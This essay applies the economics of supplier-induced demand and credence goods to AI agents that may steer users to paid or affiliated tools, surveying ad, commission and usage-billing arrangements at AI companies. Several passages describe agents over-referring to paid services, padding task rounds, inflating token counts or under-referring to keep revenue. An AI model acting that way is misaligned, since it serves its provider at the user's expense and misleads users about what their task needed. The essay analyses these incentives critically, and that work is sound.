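# Supplier-induced demand as a model for AI agents that steer users to paid tools

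## What is supplier-induced demand, and how can an AI agent be like a referring doctor?

Supplier-induced demand is the extra use of a service that results when a seller who knows more than the buyer recommends, for gain, more than a fully informed buyer would want. The term comes from health economics, where the usual example is a doctor who earns a fee for every test and orders one more than the patient's condition calls for. The patient agrees because they have no way to judge the advice. Economists have argued since the 1970s over how often this happens.

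AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and can call on outside services, are now in a similar position. An agent has to decide whether a task needs a paid service. If the company behind the agent earns money whenever the agent decides it does, the user has the same problem as the patient, because the side giving the advice profits from finding a need.

### A broad meaning and a narrow one

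In the broad sense, a doctor induces demand whenever their advice changes what a patient wants. *Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson, 2014) traces the concept to *Supplier-Induced Demand* (Evans, 1974), which described a direct influence on demand that does not work through price. The broad sense includes plenty of good medicine, such as when a doctor talks a reluctant patient into taking blood-pressure pills and the patient is better off. Johnson excludes such cases because moving patients towards what is best for them is part of a doctor's job. The narrow sense, which is the one that matters for judging advice, includes only the part of the change in demand that a fully informed patient would reject.

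Fuchs (1978), in *The Supply of Surgeons and the Demand for Operations*, illustrated the narrow idea with a diagram. Each further unit of care brings the patient less benefit than the one before, while its burden on the patient in money, time and risk stays about the same. A patient with full information and full control would stop at the quantity Q, where the benefit of the next unit just equals its burden. When a doctor chooses for the patient, demand shifts only by the gap between Q and what the doctor orders. Where there are many doctors, they may order more than Q to protect their incomes, and overworked doctors may order less.

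Fuchs warned against equating this gap with unnecessary care. If "necessary" means whatever produces the best health at any price, the necessary amount is greater than Q, so a doctor can exceed Q without ordering unnecessary care. Use can also rise without inducement. The Incidental Economist's *Supplier-induced demand vs. supply-sensitive care* points out that more supply normally means more use even when patients' wishes don't change.

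The health economist Thomas McGuire, whose definition Johnson adopts, instead judged inducement by the doctor's own view of the patient's best interests. The two standards give different results when a doctor is honestly mistaken. A surgeon who sincerely overrates an operation pushes patients past Fuchs's Q but does not induce demand under McGuire's definition, however many operations follow. The informed-client standard is easier to apply to software, because it is unclear what a program's own view of the user's interests would be.

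Neither yardstick shows whether the patient ends up in worse health, because a scan that a doctor recommends for the money can still find a medical problem. In *A re-examination of the meaning and importance of supplier-induced demand*, Labelle, Stoddart and Rice (1994) complained that twenty years of research had barely looked at this question. They proposed judging the clinical effectiveness of the service as well as the doctor's faithfulness as an agent.

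### Why medicine is the standard case

In any trade, the seller knows more than the buyer about how the product is made. Arrow (1963) points out in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* that the inequality is worse in medicine, because the doctor also knows more than the patient about what the treatment will do. A car buyer may not know how the car was built but has a fair idea of what it is good for. A patient often lacks even that knowledge about a treatment. The patient can't try the treatment first, and serious illness is too rare for anyone to learn much from experience. The missing knowledge is also hard to buy, because a patient who knew enough to judge its value would already have it.

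So the patient delegates decisions to the doctor, and Arrow's list of these includes treatment, hospitalization and referral. A referral, for a doctor or an AI agent, is a decision to send a patient or a task to a particular service. In exchange, society expects the doctor's advice about further treatment to be "completely divorced from self-interest". Arrow did not think doctors always live up to this. He saw the norm as a substitute for a guarantee that the market fails to supply, and he noted that insurance strains it, because doctors may find it convenient, or pleasing to their patients, to prescribe the more expensive drug when a third party pays.

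Evans considered what happens when doctors depart from the norm. If a doctor's finances affect how hard the doctor pushes, and in which direction, then a model of demand that leaves out the doctor's behaviour is incomplete. Such a model can also wrongly predict lower prices in areas with more doctors, where prices may actually be higher. Evans judged evidence from Canada and the United States consistent with a large influence, with output responding to the stock of doctors at a rate of around 80 per cent. Economists usually describe the relationship in terms of agency, in which a principal (the patient) employs an agent (the doctor) to act for them. When their interests conflict, a perfect agent follows the principal's preferences, while an imperfect agent makes the decision that serves the agent. *The Australian mental health system* treats imperfect agency as central to the induced-demand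 hypothesis.

Much of the theory's public influence came from an older observation about hospital beds. In 1959 the health services researcher Milton Roemer and a colleague reported that places with more hospital beds per person also used more hospital days per person. The popular version, Roemer's law, is that in an insured population a bed built is a bed filled. American states took the idea seriously, and Delamater, Messina and colleagues (2013), in *Do More Hospital Beds Lead to Higher Hospitalization Rates?*, counted 35 with programmes that make providers show an unmet need before they build or expand.

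The size of the effect is much less certain than the slogan suggests. Ginsburg (1983), in *Bed availability and hospital utilization*, found that earlier estimates ranged from no effect to a one-to-one relationship. Ginsburg estimated that, for patients on Medicare (the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people), 10 per cent more beds per head led to about 4 per cent more hospital use. Delamater and colleagues studied more than a million admissions in Michigan in 2010 and found a positive relationship between bed availability and hospital use at every geographic scale they tried. They allowed for income, insurance, age and the local rate of heart attacks, strokes and hip fractures, conditions for which doctors have little doubt about whether to admit a patient.

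Even so, bed counts are weak evidence of inducement in the narrow sense. New beds may go to people who already needed one and were waiting, hospitals may build where people are sicker, and the doctor who admits a patient may not earn anything from the bed. Delamater and colleagues cite a suggestion by the researcher John Wennberg that doctors respond to a half-conscious awareness that beds are available. If so, availability would raise use without anyone seeking a profit.

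### Credence goods, or the trouble with garages

Medical care is a credence good, a term Darby and Karni (1973) introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* for a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was needed. Most purchases are easier to judge. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give petrol as an example of a good that everyone already understands, clothes as one that buyers can inspect in the shop, and wine as one that they can judge after drinking it.

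Suppose a car breaks down and needs only a small engine adjustment, but the garage replaces the whole engine. The owner can see that the car runs, but not that the adjustment would have worked just as well. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) use this example in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* to distinguish three wrongs. Replacing an engine that needed only an adjustment is overtreatment. Making an adjustment when the car needed a new engine is undertreatment. Making the adjustment the car needed but billing for a new engine is overcharging.

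How a dishonest garage cheats depends on what the customer can check. If the customer can see only whether the car runs, overcharging is more profitable than unnecessary repairs, because the garage can bill for a new engine without paying for one. If the customer asks to take the replaced part home, the garage has to do the work it bills for, and its remaining way to earn more is to do work the car doesn't need. Checking the bill therefore doesn't stop overtreatment by itself, and may encourage it.

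### What an AI agent does when it picks a tool

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text in response to its input. On its own, the model can only write. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds ordinary software that gives it the user's request, standing instructions from the company, and a list of tools, such as a web search, a calculator, a booking service and a translation service. The list gives each tool's name, a description in plain words and the inputs it requires.

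The model then writes either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. If it writes a tool call, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. A long task can take dozens of rounds, and many users read only the final answer.

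For a given step, an agent can often do the work itself, call a free tool or call a paid one. The model makes this choice through the same process that produces the rest of its output, and the choice depends on the request, the tool descriptions, the company's instructions and habits from its training. If a paid tool is described as recommended for all legal documents, the model will probably call it for more of them. An agent acting purely for the user would call it only when the likely improvement was worth the price to that user. Doing the work itself also costs money, since it takes computing, and some users pay by the amount they use.

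An agent makes a referral when it passes a step of a task to an outside service. A self-referral is one to a service in which the referrer or the referrer's owner has a financial interest. A doctor self-refers by sending a patient for a scan at an imaging centre the doctor partly owns, and an agent does so by calling an affiliated service, meaning one that its provider owns or that pays its provider for sending it business.

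| In medicine | With an AI agent | Part played |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | User | Has the need and relies on the advice |
| Doctor | Agent | Judges what the case requires and makes the referral |
| Clinic owner | AI company | Sets the conditions under which the adviser works |
| Imaging centre | Paid tool | Supplies the service and collects the fee |
| Insurer | Whoever pays the bill: the user, an employer, a client | Bears the cost, often without seeing the decision |

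A log of tool calls is like the replaced part that a garage leaves in the boot of the car. It can prove that the paid tool ran, which guards against overcharging, but not that the task needed the tool.

The analogy is weaker than the table suggests in one respect. A doctor who owns a share of the imaging centre profits from referrals to it, but a language model earns nothing from a tool call, because the money goes to the company that owns the model. Profit can therefore influence recommendations only through the company's decisions about which tools to list, how to describe them, what the standing instructions favour and which behaviour to reward in training. Staff may create this link on purpose, or it may arise unintentionally, for instance if the company trains the model towards a measure of success that happens to rise with sales. The nearest medical counterpart is perhaps a salaried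 doctor who has no stake in the scanner but whose employer designs the order form.

### A document to translate

Suppose a user gives an agent a three-page letter in Portuguese and asks for it in English. The agent can translate the letter itself, use a free online translator, or send it to a service that charges $40 and has a human translator check the result. Because the agent's provider owns the $40 service, sending the letter there is a self-referral whatever the letter contains, but it is unnecessary only if a cheaper option, including doing nothing more, would have served the user as well.

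If the letter is from a cousin and the user wants the news, referring them to the $40 human translator is unnecessary. This is true even if the translator does a good job, because the user has no use for the extra polish. The referral is also unnecessary if the last page of the document turns out to be an English version, because then the user needed no translation.

If the letter were instead a birth certificate for an immigration office that accepts only certified translations, the user would need a paid human translator, and the referral would be sound even though the provider profits from it. But if an equally acceptable translator charged $25 and would deliver just as soon, choosing the $40 service would fail the test, because the user didn't need that particular service. An agent that translated the certificate itself and called the job finished would commit the opposite fault, undertreatment.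 If the $40 service billed for a human check that no human made, it would be overcharging, even if the referral was sensible.

A contract is a harder case because a free translation will probably be accurate, but a mistake could be expensive. Informed users might reasonably differ over whether the reassurance of a human check is worth $40. Fuchs's caution about the word "necessary" applies here, because an agent told to maximize accuracy will buy the check every time, while one told to weigh accuracy against price will sometimes skip it. The agent could settle many such cases by asking what the translation is for and stating the price.

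Supplier-induced demand requires that the supplier's gain helped to produce the recommendation, so an unnecessary referral alone doesn't prove it. The agent may have sent the cousin's letter to the paid service through bad judgement, and might have wasted the user's $40 just as readily on a company with no connection to its provider. The evidence has to include what the same agent would have chosen for the same letter if its provider had owned no translation service.

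## How do AI companies earn money from where their agents send users?

The provider in the translation example profited because it owned the paid service. As of late 2026, AI companies also earn commissions, sell advertisements and charge for the amount of work their models do. The first four arrangements below are ordered from most to least similar to a doctor's financial stake in a referral. Billing by usage comes last because it involves no outside seller.

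| Arrangement | Who pays whom | What triggers payment | Documented | Only feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own services | User pays another arm of the same company | Buying or using the service | The ownership | Companies tune agents to prefer the in-house option |
| Commissions | Seller pays the AI company or a tool's operator | A completed purchase | Checkout fees and affiliate links | The size of the commission affects the advice |
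| Labelled advertisements | Advertiser pays the AI company | A view or a click | Large programmes at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft | Advertisers influence the answer |
| Sponsored agents | Advertiser pays the AI company | Probably the click that opens the chat | A US test since September 2026 | Users take the seller's agent for a neutral adviser |
| Billing by usage | User pays the AI company | Each unit of text or each call | Metered prices | Companies lengthen the work or inflate the count |

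### The provider's own services

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out cloud computing and make AI agents that write software. Suppose a shopkeeper asks one of these agents to build a website. The agent has to choose where to host the site, and if it picks its provider's cloud, the shopkeeper may pay that provider every month for years. This is a self-referral, and the provider doesn't need a kickback (a payment for referrals) to profit from it, because the shopkeeper already pays the provider directly.

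Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, use the term "platform self-preferencing" for a company's AI favouring the company's own products. They distinguish it from advertising because no outsider pays for it. They note that an AI model can name a particular software library or service in the code it writes, which directly affects what the user will spend. A "sponsored" label doesn't fit self-preferencing, because there is no sponsor. A promise to keep advertisers out of the answers still leaves the company free to favour its own products.

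The ownership is public, but it is much harder to establish whether a company has acted on it. An agent might choose its provider's cloud because the company told it to, or because the company's engineers built better tools for the cloud they know best, in which case the user may be better off.

### Commissions on purchases

A seller who pays by commission pays only when a purchase follows, so the referrer earns more by sending people who buy. Several AI companies now let users buy things without leaving the chat. Qiu and Mei's examples include OpenAI's Instant Checkout, Microsoft's Copilot Checkout and Perplexity's Instant Buy.

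When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay it a small fee on each completed purchase, and that the fee would not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But it also listed the availability of Instant Checkout among the factors it used to rank merchants selling the same product. Offering Instant Checkout, which earned OpenAI a fee, could therefore improve a merchant's ranking, even though merchants couldn't pay for a higher position directly. Qiu and Mei report that, according to Perplexity's help page, companies can't pay for a place among related products, but this policy would still allow Perplexity to take a commission on sales.

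Users can't easily tell from the screen whether an AI company earns money from a link. In December 2025, before ChatGPT had any advertising programme, a paying subscriber who had asked it about Windows disk encryption complained of seeing advertisements for the retailer Target. Gizmodo explained that these were store links, and that Target had recently announced a feature connecting ChatGPT users to its online shop.

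Advertising may also be moving towards commissions. The Keyword, a marketing site, describes a pilot in which an advertiser pays OpenAI only when a user completes an agreed action, such as a purchase. OpenAI has not confirmed the pilot. If the description is right, the payment would effectively be a commission.

There is better evidence for commissions inside the tools that agents call. Many of these tools run on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 public MCP servers in November 2026. It found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57 per cent), and 226 returned advertisements in response to test queries. Server operators had inserted more than half of these advertisements themselves, mostly as affiliate links, which contain a code that identifies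 whom a shop should pay for sending the customer.

Here the commission goes to whoever runs the tool, and the AI company may earn nothing. Similarly, an honest family doctor may refer a patient to a specialist who is paid to send patients to a particular laboratory, and the family doctor's independence doesn't protect the patient from that second referral.

Agents often get little indication that a result is an advertisement. Pouryousef and colleagues found that only 9.3 per cent of the advertisements carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9 per cent of the links hid their destination. They also found that 42.2 per cent of the advertisements had no label, advertiser's name, reason for the selection, statement of the commercial relationship or separation from ordinary results. Even a clear label reaches the model only as text, and the user won't see it unless the model includes it in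 its response.

The researchers also reworded their queries without changing the subject, for instance by asking to buy something online. The servers then returned substantially different advertisements, but each tool's disclosure stayed the same. A user who sounds ready to buy may therefore get different paid links without being any better informed about them.

The 0.57 per cent is a minimum, because another 159,724 servers required credentials and the researchers could not see what these showed their users. They also could not confirm that any operator had received a payment. Still, advertising in agents' tools appears to be rare so far, and most of what exists is poorly labelled.

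### Advertisements in ChatGPT

An advertisement beneath an answer is more like a poster in a doctor's waiting room than a doctor's share in an imaging centre. The practice earns money from the poster, but the treatment stays the same as long as the doctor ignores it.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced plans in January 2026 to put advertisements at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers for free users and for subscribers to Go, an $8-a-month plan. The US test began on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it covered logged-in adults on those two plans, and the more expensive plans had no advertisements. Free users could opt out if they accepted fewer messages a day. OpenAI matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation and can draw on the user's past chats and reactions to advertisements. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but not the conversations.

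At first, advertisers paid for every thousand times their ad appeared. In May, OpenAI added the option of paying only for clicks, along with tools for measuring whether a purchase followed (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). On its help page for advertisers, OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click and describes a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly what was needed to beat the runner-up. The auction also takes relevance into account, so a well-matched ad can beat a higher bid. By October, a custom language model was interpreting what users wanted over several turns of conversation and running the auctions, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

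OpenAI said in March that it would expand its advertising programme to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August it had launched the programme in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives the company's goal as $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030.

OpenAI's central promise is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It labels each ad as sponsored and separates it visually from the answer. A May 2026 screenshot from NAI, an advertising industry body, shows a Volkswagen ad below an answer about the best self-driving cars, followed by a notice to users that the ad didn't influence the answer.

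The visual separation of ads from answers is well documented, but it is harder to check whether ads influence the answers. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* offers some indirect evidence. The company, which sells search-marketing software, ran more than 50,000 commercial prompts and found ads on 25.94 per cent of them, according to Search Engine Land's report. In 96.37 per cent of placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This is consistent with OpenAI keeping its promise, but doesn't prove it, because an answer can favour a company without citing it.

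It is also OpenAI's own promise, and the company has already revised other parts of its policy. In February it kept advertisements away from health, mental health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance advertisements. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) counts four changes to the rules since March.

A company that sells advertisements earns more when its assistant's conversations turn to shopping, even if advertisers have no influence over the answers. An OpenAI executive told AdExchanger in June that about 20 per cent of users' questions have direct commercial intent, and that a question about the best time to visit the Alps might predict later purchases. OpenAI could train ChatGPT to bring up hotels more often and still keep the advertisements labelled below the answers. There is no evidence that it has trained ChatGPT this way. The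 NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users cannot audit this because they cannot inspect the training.

Sellers can also try to influence answers without paying the AI company. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* describes how TIME magazine produces articles for AI systems to read, which include information that brands pay to add. Perplexity has reportedly blocked the sponsored material. Another assistant that used it could drop the "sponsored" label when turning the article into a recommendation.

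### Who sees the advertisements

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution in October 2026, analyses who sees advertisements on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. The three had published an audit with Ro Encarnación in August. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers.

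Accounts linked to lower median household incomes were more likely to receive advertisements. Each extra $1,000 of income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98, so an extra $10,000 would reduce the odds by about 18 per cent. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but warned that their sample was too small to be conclusive.

The audit can't show what caused the income pattern. Advertisers may have targeted certain groups, or the simulated users may have discussed different topics. The audit also measured who received advertisements, not whether anyone received worse advice. But if advertising started to affect the answers, poorer users would probably be harmed more, especially since people who can afford a more expensive plan avoid the advertisements.

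### Sponsored agents

In *Reimagining advertising with AI* (16 September 2026), OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents with selected advertisers in the United States. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors.

Observers had spotted the feature in OpenAI's advertising software in July. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026), OpenAI first scans the advertiser's website and builds a profile of the business. The advertiser then adds its own instructions, product lists, tools for live data and forms for collecting customers' details. The advertiser's campaign leads to the agent instead of a web page, which suggests that the advertiser pays for the click, although OpenAI may charge differently once the test ends.

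The payer openly shapes a sponsored agent's answers. OpenAI labels the conversation and describes it as separate from both ChatGPT's independent answers and the user's original conversation, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026). The user is like a patient who has left the doctor's office and is talking to a drug company's representative down the hall.

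That makes the arrangement resemble a self-referral less than a commission does, provided the user notices the move from ChatGPT to the seller's agent. Users may miss it because both conversations take place in the same app and in much the same style. Someone who trusts ChatGPT may then trust the seller's agent too, and an agent that can ask customers what matters to them has more opportunity to persuade than a banner ad does.

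### What Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic promise

Since May 2025, Google has shown desktop users advertisements in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that the advertisements reached eleven more countries at the end of 2025. They can appear above or below the summary and, in some markets, within it, so Google separates them from the AI's text less than OpenAI does. In January 2026, Google said it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app, which is a much weaker commitment than a promise never to carry them. Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of any there as of May.

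Microsoft places ads below the answers in Copilot, its assistant, and uses the whole conversation to select them. A short introduction, which Microsoft calls an "ad voice", explains how the ad relates to the conversation. The introduction gives the user more information than a label alone would, but it also makes the ad sound more like part of the advice.

Amazon earns money whenever its shopping assistant, Rufus, helps sell something, either from Amazon's own stock or through fees on other sellers. Amazon also sells ads. In 2024, the year it launched Rufus, it told advertisers that their ads could appear in the assistant and that Rufus might write text to accompany them based on the conversation.

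Anthropic has made the strongest promise of the four. It says its assistant, Claude, will not show sponsored links beside conversations, let advertisers influence its responses, or include third-party product placements that the user didn't ask for. As Qiu and Mei report it, the promise does not mention commissions or cover Anthropic's own products. Anthropic also charges developers by usage, so it still has a financial interest in what its agents do, even without advertisements.

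### Billing by usage

AI companies commonly charge developers for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Some services charge for each call instead. Either way, longer work brings in more revenue, even if the agent never sends the user anywhere else. The medical counterpart is a doctor who charges for each visit and decides how many visits the patient needs.

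An agent's cost can rise faster than the number of rounds it runs, because the model typically rereads the whole record of the task at each round. Suppose each round adds 1,000 tokens to the record. Over 10 rounds the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000, or 55,000 tokens. Over 20 rounds it reads 210,000, nearly four times as many. Providers often discount text that the model has read before, which makes the increase smaller. More revenue doesn't always mean more profit, since the extra computing costs the provider money and a customer with a large bill may switch to a competitor. On a flat monthly subscription, the provider has an incentive to limit the number of rounds, because each extra one costs it money and brings in no revenue.

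Customers can't easily check the bill even when they can see all the text. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can often split the same word in more than one way, so "translation" might count as one token or two. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) showed in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that a provider could report more tokens for the same text than the model used, and that the customer couldn't prove it. They built a method for overcharging that would be profitable without looking suspicious. They propose charging by the character instead, because anyone can count characters.

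Counting characters doesn't help with text that the customer never sees. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers may charge for this reasoning while keeping it hidden. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside auditor check coded fingerprints of the hidden tokens, which the provider has to supply. In experiments, this method detected inflated counts up to 94.7 per cent of the time. Both papers show that inflated bills are possible, and neither accuses a particular company of sending them.

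Even an accurate token count would not prevent overtreatment, just as a garage can show a customer the part it replaced even if the repair was unnecessary. If an agent takes 20 rounds on a task that needed 10, the bill can count every token correctly and still charge the user for the 10 extra rounds.

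## When does it pay an adviser to recommend more than the client needs?

A commission gives an adviser a reason to recommend a paid service, but the adviser may dislike giving bad advice, may have to spend time persuading the client, and may lose the client. Economists have two standard models of this trade-off. They use the inducement model, which comes from research on doctors, to study how far a doctor will go beyond what the patient needs. They use the credence-goods model to work out which choice the seller's prices make most profitable in a single repair or treatment.

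### Where an inducing doctor stops

Suppose a doctor makes a $60 profit on every scan. Ordering one scan that the patient doesn't need bothers the doctor about as much as losing $15. A second bothers the doctor as much as losing $30, because it is harder to justify and takes longer to explain, and the amount rises by $15 with each further scan. The doctor gains from the first three unneeded scans, breaks even on the fourth and would lose on the fifth, so the doctor stops at four.

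McGuire and Pauly (1991) developed the general version of this model. The health economist Mark Pauly had earlier written that doctors would rather tell the truth but "would be willing to surrender some accuracy for some amount of money income" (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Physician behavior and demand inducement*). Anyone willing to make that trade will induce some demand if the margin is high enough.

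*The Physician Labor Market in a Managed Care-Dominated Environment* (Hirth and Chernew, 1999) restates the model and adds the risk that patients leave. The doctor in this model cares about income, leisure and the discomfort of pushing patients towards care they don't need. The right-hand column below gives a rough equivalent for a company that runs an AI agent.

| Symbol | For a doctor | For a company with an AI agent |
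|---|---|---|
| I | How hard the doctor pushes beyond what an informed patient would choose | How strongly the company's design favours paid tools |
| X | Services per patient, which rise with I | Paid calls per user |
| n | Number of patients, which falls as I rises | Number of users |
| N | Average number of patients per doctor in the area, which no single doctor controls | Average number of users per company |
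| m | Fee minus the cost of supplies and staff, per service | Commission minus the cost of making the call |
| t | Hours of the doctor's own time per service | Close to zero |

The doctor sells Q = n × X services a day, earns m × Q and has 24 − t × Q hours left over. Let Q′ be the number of extra services that the doctor sells by pushing slightly harder. Let a be the value to the doctor of one more dollar, b the value of one more free hour, and d the discomfort of the extra push. The doctor stops where

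Q′ × (a × m − b × t) = d.

The left side is the gain from pushing slightly harder, minus the value of the lost time, and the right side is the discomfort the doctor feels from doing so. Q′ shrinks as the doctor pushes harder, because patients start to leave. Beyond some point, pushing harder reduces total sales because the departures outweigh the extra services sold to those who stay. A doctor who feels no discomfort (d = 0) pushes to that point, and one who feels some stops earlier.

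A company has no conscience of its own, although its staff do, and a tool call takes almost no human time. The risk of losing users is therefore probably the main limit on how often an AI company recommends paid tools that users don't need, but users leave over bad advice only if they notice it.

*Physician agency* (McGuire, 2000) distinguishes changing what patients want from deciding how much of a service they get, and reserves the term "physician-induced demand" for the former. An AI agent that calls paid tools without asking is deciding how much the user gets, so it may also avoid the effort of persuasion.

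Hirth and Chernew used the model to study what happens when doctors lose patients for outside reasons (a fall in N). Under most of their assumptions, the doctors push their remaining patients harder to accept care. This can make up for most or all of the early losses, but not indefinitely, because those patients will accept only so much.

### Why a lower fee can mean more treatment

Suppose an insurer cuts the fee, and the doctor's margin on a scan falls from $60 to $45. If nothing else changes, the doctor now breaks even on the third unneeded scan and stops there. The doctor induces less demand because doing so pays less, which is called the substitution effect.

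But the doctor is also poorer, so each dollar matters more (the income effect). Suppose the doctor now values at only $9 the discomfort once valued at $15. The discomfort of the fifth unneeded scan is then valued at $45, which equals what the scan earns, so the doctor goes from four scans to five. Volume rises after a fee cut if the income effect is stronger than the substitution effect.

McGuire and Pauly's model has two extremes. With no income effect, the doctor maximizes profit, and a lower fee never leads to more inducement. With a very strong income effect, the doctor aims for a fixed income. If the margin on a scan falls from $60 to $45, a doctor who used to sell 120 scans needs to sell 160 to keep making $7,200. McGuire concluded in a later review that the evidence contradicts this target-income theory, although he also found that doctors don't purely maximize profit. Between the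 extremes, a lower fee can raise or lower volume, and any increase recovers only part of the lost income.

The income effect of a fee cut is strongest when the fee provides much of the doctor's income. Johnson points out that if the cut affects only one service, the doctor also has a reason to recommend other services more. Field studies of fee cuts have found both increases and decreases in volume.

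A company is probably closer to the profit-maximizing extreme than a doctor with a mortgage. If so, lowering a commission should reduce the company's incentive to steer users. But a company whose managers are trying to hit a revenue target could respond by steering more.

### Small problems and big problems

The inducement model takes it for granted that the adviser can push the client. Dulleck and Kerschbamer instead derive what a seller will do from the prices and from what the customer can check. Their customer knows that something is wrong but not how serious it is. The model has these parts:

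- With probability h the problem is big, and with probability 1 − h it is small.
- A cheap treatment costs the seller c and fixes only a small problem. An expensive treatment costs the seller C and fixes either.
- The customer gains v if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't.
- The seller posts a price p for the cheap treatment and P for the expensive one. The customer sees both prices and decides whether to come in.
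- The seller then diagnoses the problem without error, chooses a treatment and sends the bill.

In the simplest version, all customers are alike and anyone who comes in has to accept the treatment. The problem can be big or small and the treatment cheap or expensive, and the customer ends up satisfied in three of these four cases. Only a customer with a big problem who gets the cheap treatment finds out that the seller chose wrongly.

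The experiments described below use h = 1/2, c = 2, C = 6 and v = 10. A customer who stays at home keeps 1.6. Several sellers compete, and prices are whole numbers.

With no rules, a selfish seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one. Customers expect this, so they come only if the higher price is 3 or less. Half of them get their problem fixed, so the average customer gains 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2.

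Liability requires the seller to solve the problem, so customers with big problems now get the expensive treatment. Those with small problems get the cheap one, because the seller has no reason to spend 6 when 2 is enough. The seller still bills everyone at the higher price, but competition lowers that price to 5. The average customer gains 5, and overcharging only moves money from people with small problems to people with big ones.

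Verifiability means the customer can check which treatment the seller gave, as a motorist can by asking for the replaced part. The seller then has to bill for the work actually done, and whether giving the wrong treatment is profitable depends on the margin on each treatment.

### Why equal margins remove the motive

When a seller can bill only for the treatment it provides, its margin is the price of that treatment minus its cost. Suppose the cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and the expensive one costs 6. At prices of 4 and 9, the margins are 2 and 3, so a selfish seller gives everyone the expensive treatment. At prices of 5 and 7, the margins are 3 and 1, so everyone gets the cheap one. At prices of 3 and 7, the seller makes 1 either way and has no reason to misreport the diagnosis.

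Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market can reach equal margins without a regulator, because customers infer from the prices what a seller will do. Always giving the expensive treatment wastes (1 − h) × (C − c) = 2 per customer on average, while always giving the cheap one loses h × (v − (C − c)) = 3, because half the customers' problems go unsolved. A seller with equal margins avoids both losses and can offer customers a better deal, so other sellers have to do the same or lose their business. At prices of 3 and 7, the average customer gains 5, the same as under liability.

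Dulleck and Kerschbamer see a possible example in garages that charge one hourly rate for every job and use standard times for each repair. They also mention travel agents and insurance brokers who earn similar amounts whichever product the customer picks.

The result depends on the generous assumptions that a seller who earns the same either way will be honest and that customers know the seller's costs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call the second assumption very strong. Someone using an AI agent can often see what a tool charges but not what it pays the agent's provider, so they can't tell whether the margins are equal, though an auditor or regulator with access to the contracts could.

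Customers also have to be alike. If some are more likely than others to have a big problem, a seller without competitors may offer a choice of price lists. The lower-risk customers then pay for a proper diagnosis, while the others buy the expensive treatment at a reduced price, whether or not they need it.

### A commission on a translation

Suppose an AI company charges $2 when its agent translates a document and spends $0.50 on computing, leaving $1.50. The agent can instead send the document to an outside service that charges the user $10 and has a human check the result. The company then doesn't collect the $2 fee and spends $0.10 forwarding the document, but the service pays it a commission of k dollars.

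The company earns $1.50 if the agent does the work and k − $0.10 if it refers the user. The two are equal when k is $1.60, or 16 per cent of the service's price. Above that, the company always earns more from a referral, even if the user has no use for a human check.

The company can gain much less than the user loses. With a $2 commission, the company makes an extra 40 cents from each unnecessary referral, while the user pays $10 for something that would have cost $2.

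Now suppose that users discover an unnecessary referral with probability q, and that each discovery costs the company $20 in refunds and lost business. An unnecessary referral then pays only if k − 0.10 − 20q > 1.50, or k > 1.60 + 20q.

| Document that needs no human check | Chance that the user finds out | Commission above which the referral pays |
|---|---|---|
| Long contract that the user only wants to skim | 2% | $2.00 |
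| Business email | 10% | $3.60 |
| Letter from a cousin | 30% | $7.60 |

At a commission of $4, the company gains by over-referring the contract and the email but not the letter. Like the doctor, it stops where the expected cost of discovery equals the margin. Over-referral therefore concentrates in borderline cases, where even an attentive user can't easily tell that the agent chose badly. Raising the $20 penalty has the same effect as raising the chance of detection by the same proportion.

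### When the agent refers too little

If the commission is zero, the company still has a reason to bias the agent's advice. The company earns $1.50 when the agent does the work and loses 10 cents when the agent refers the user, so it has a reason to keep users who need a human check.

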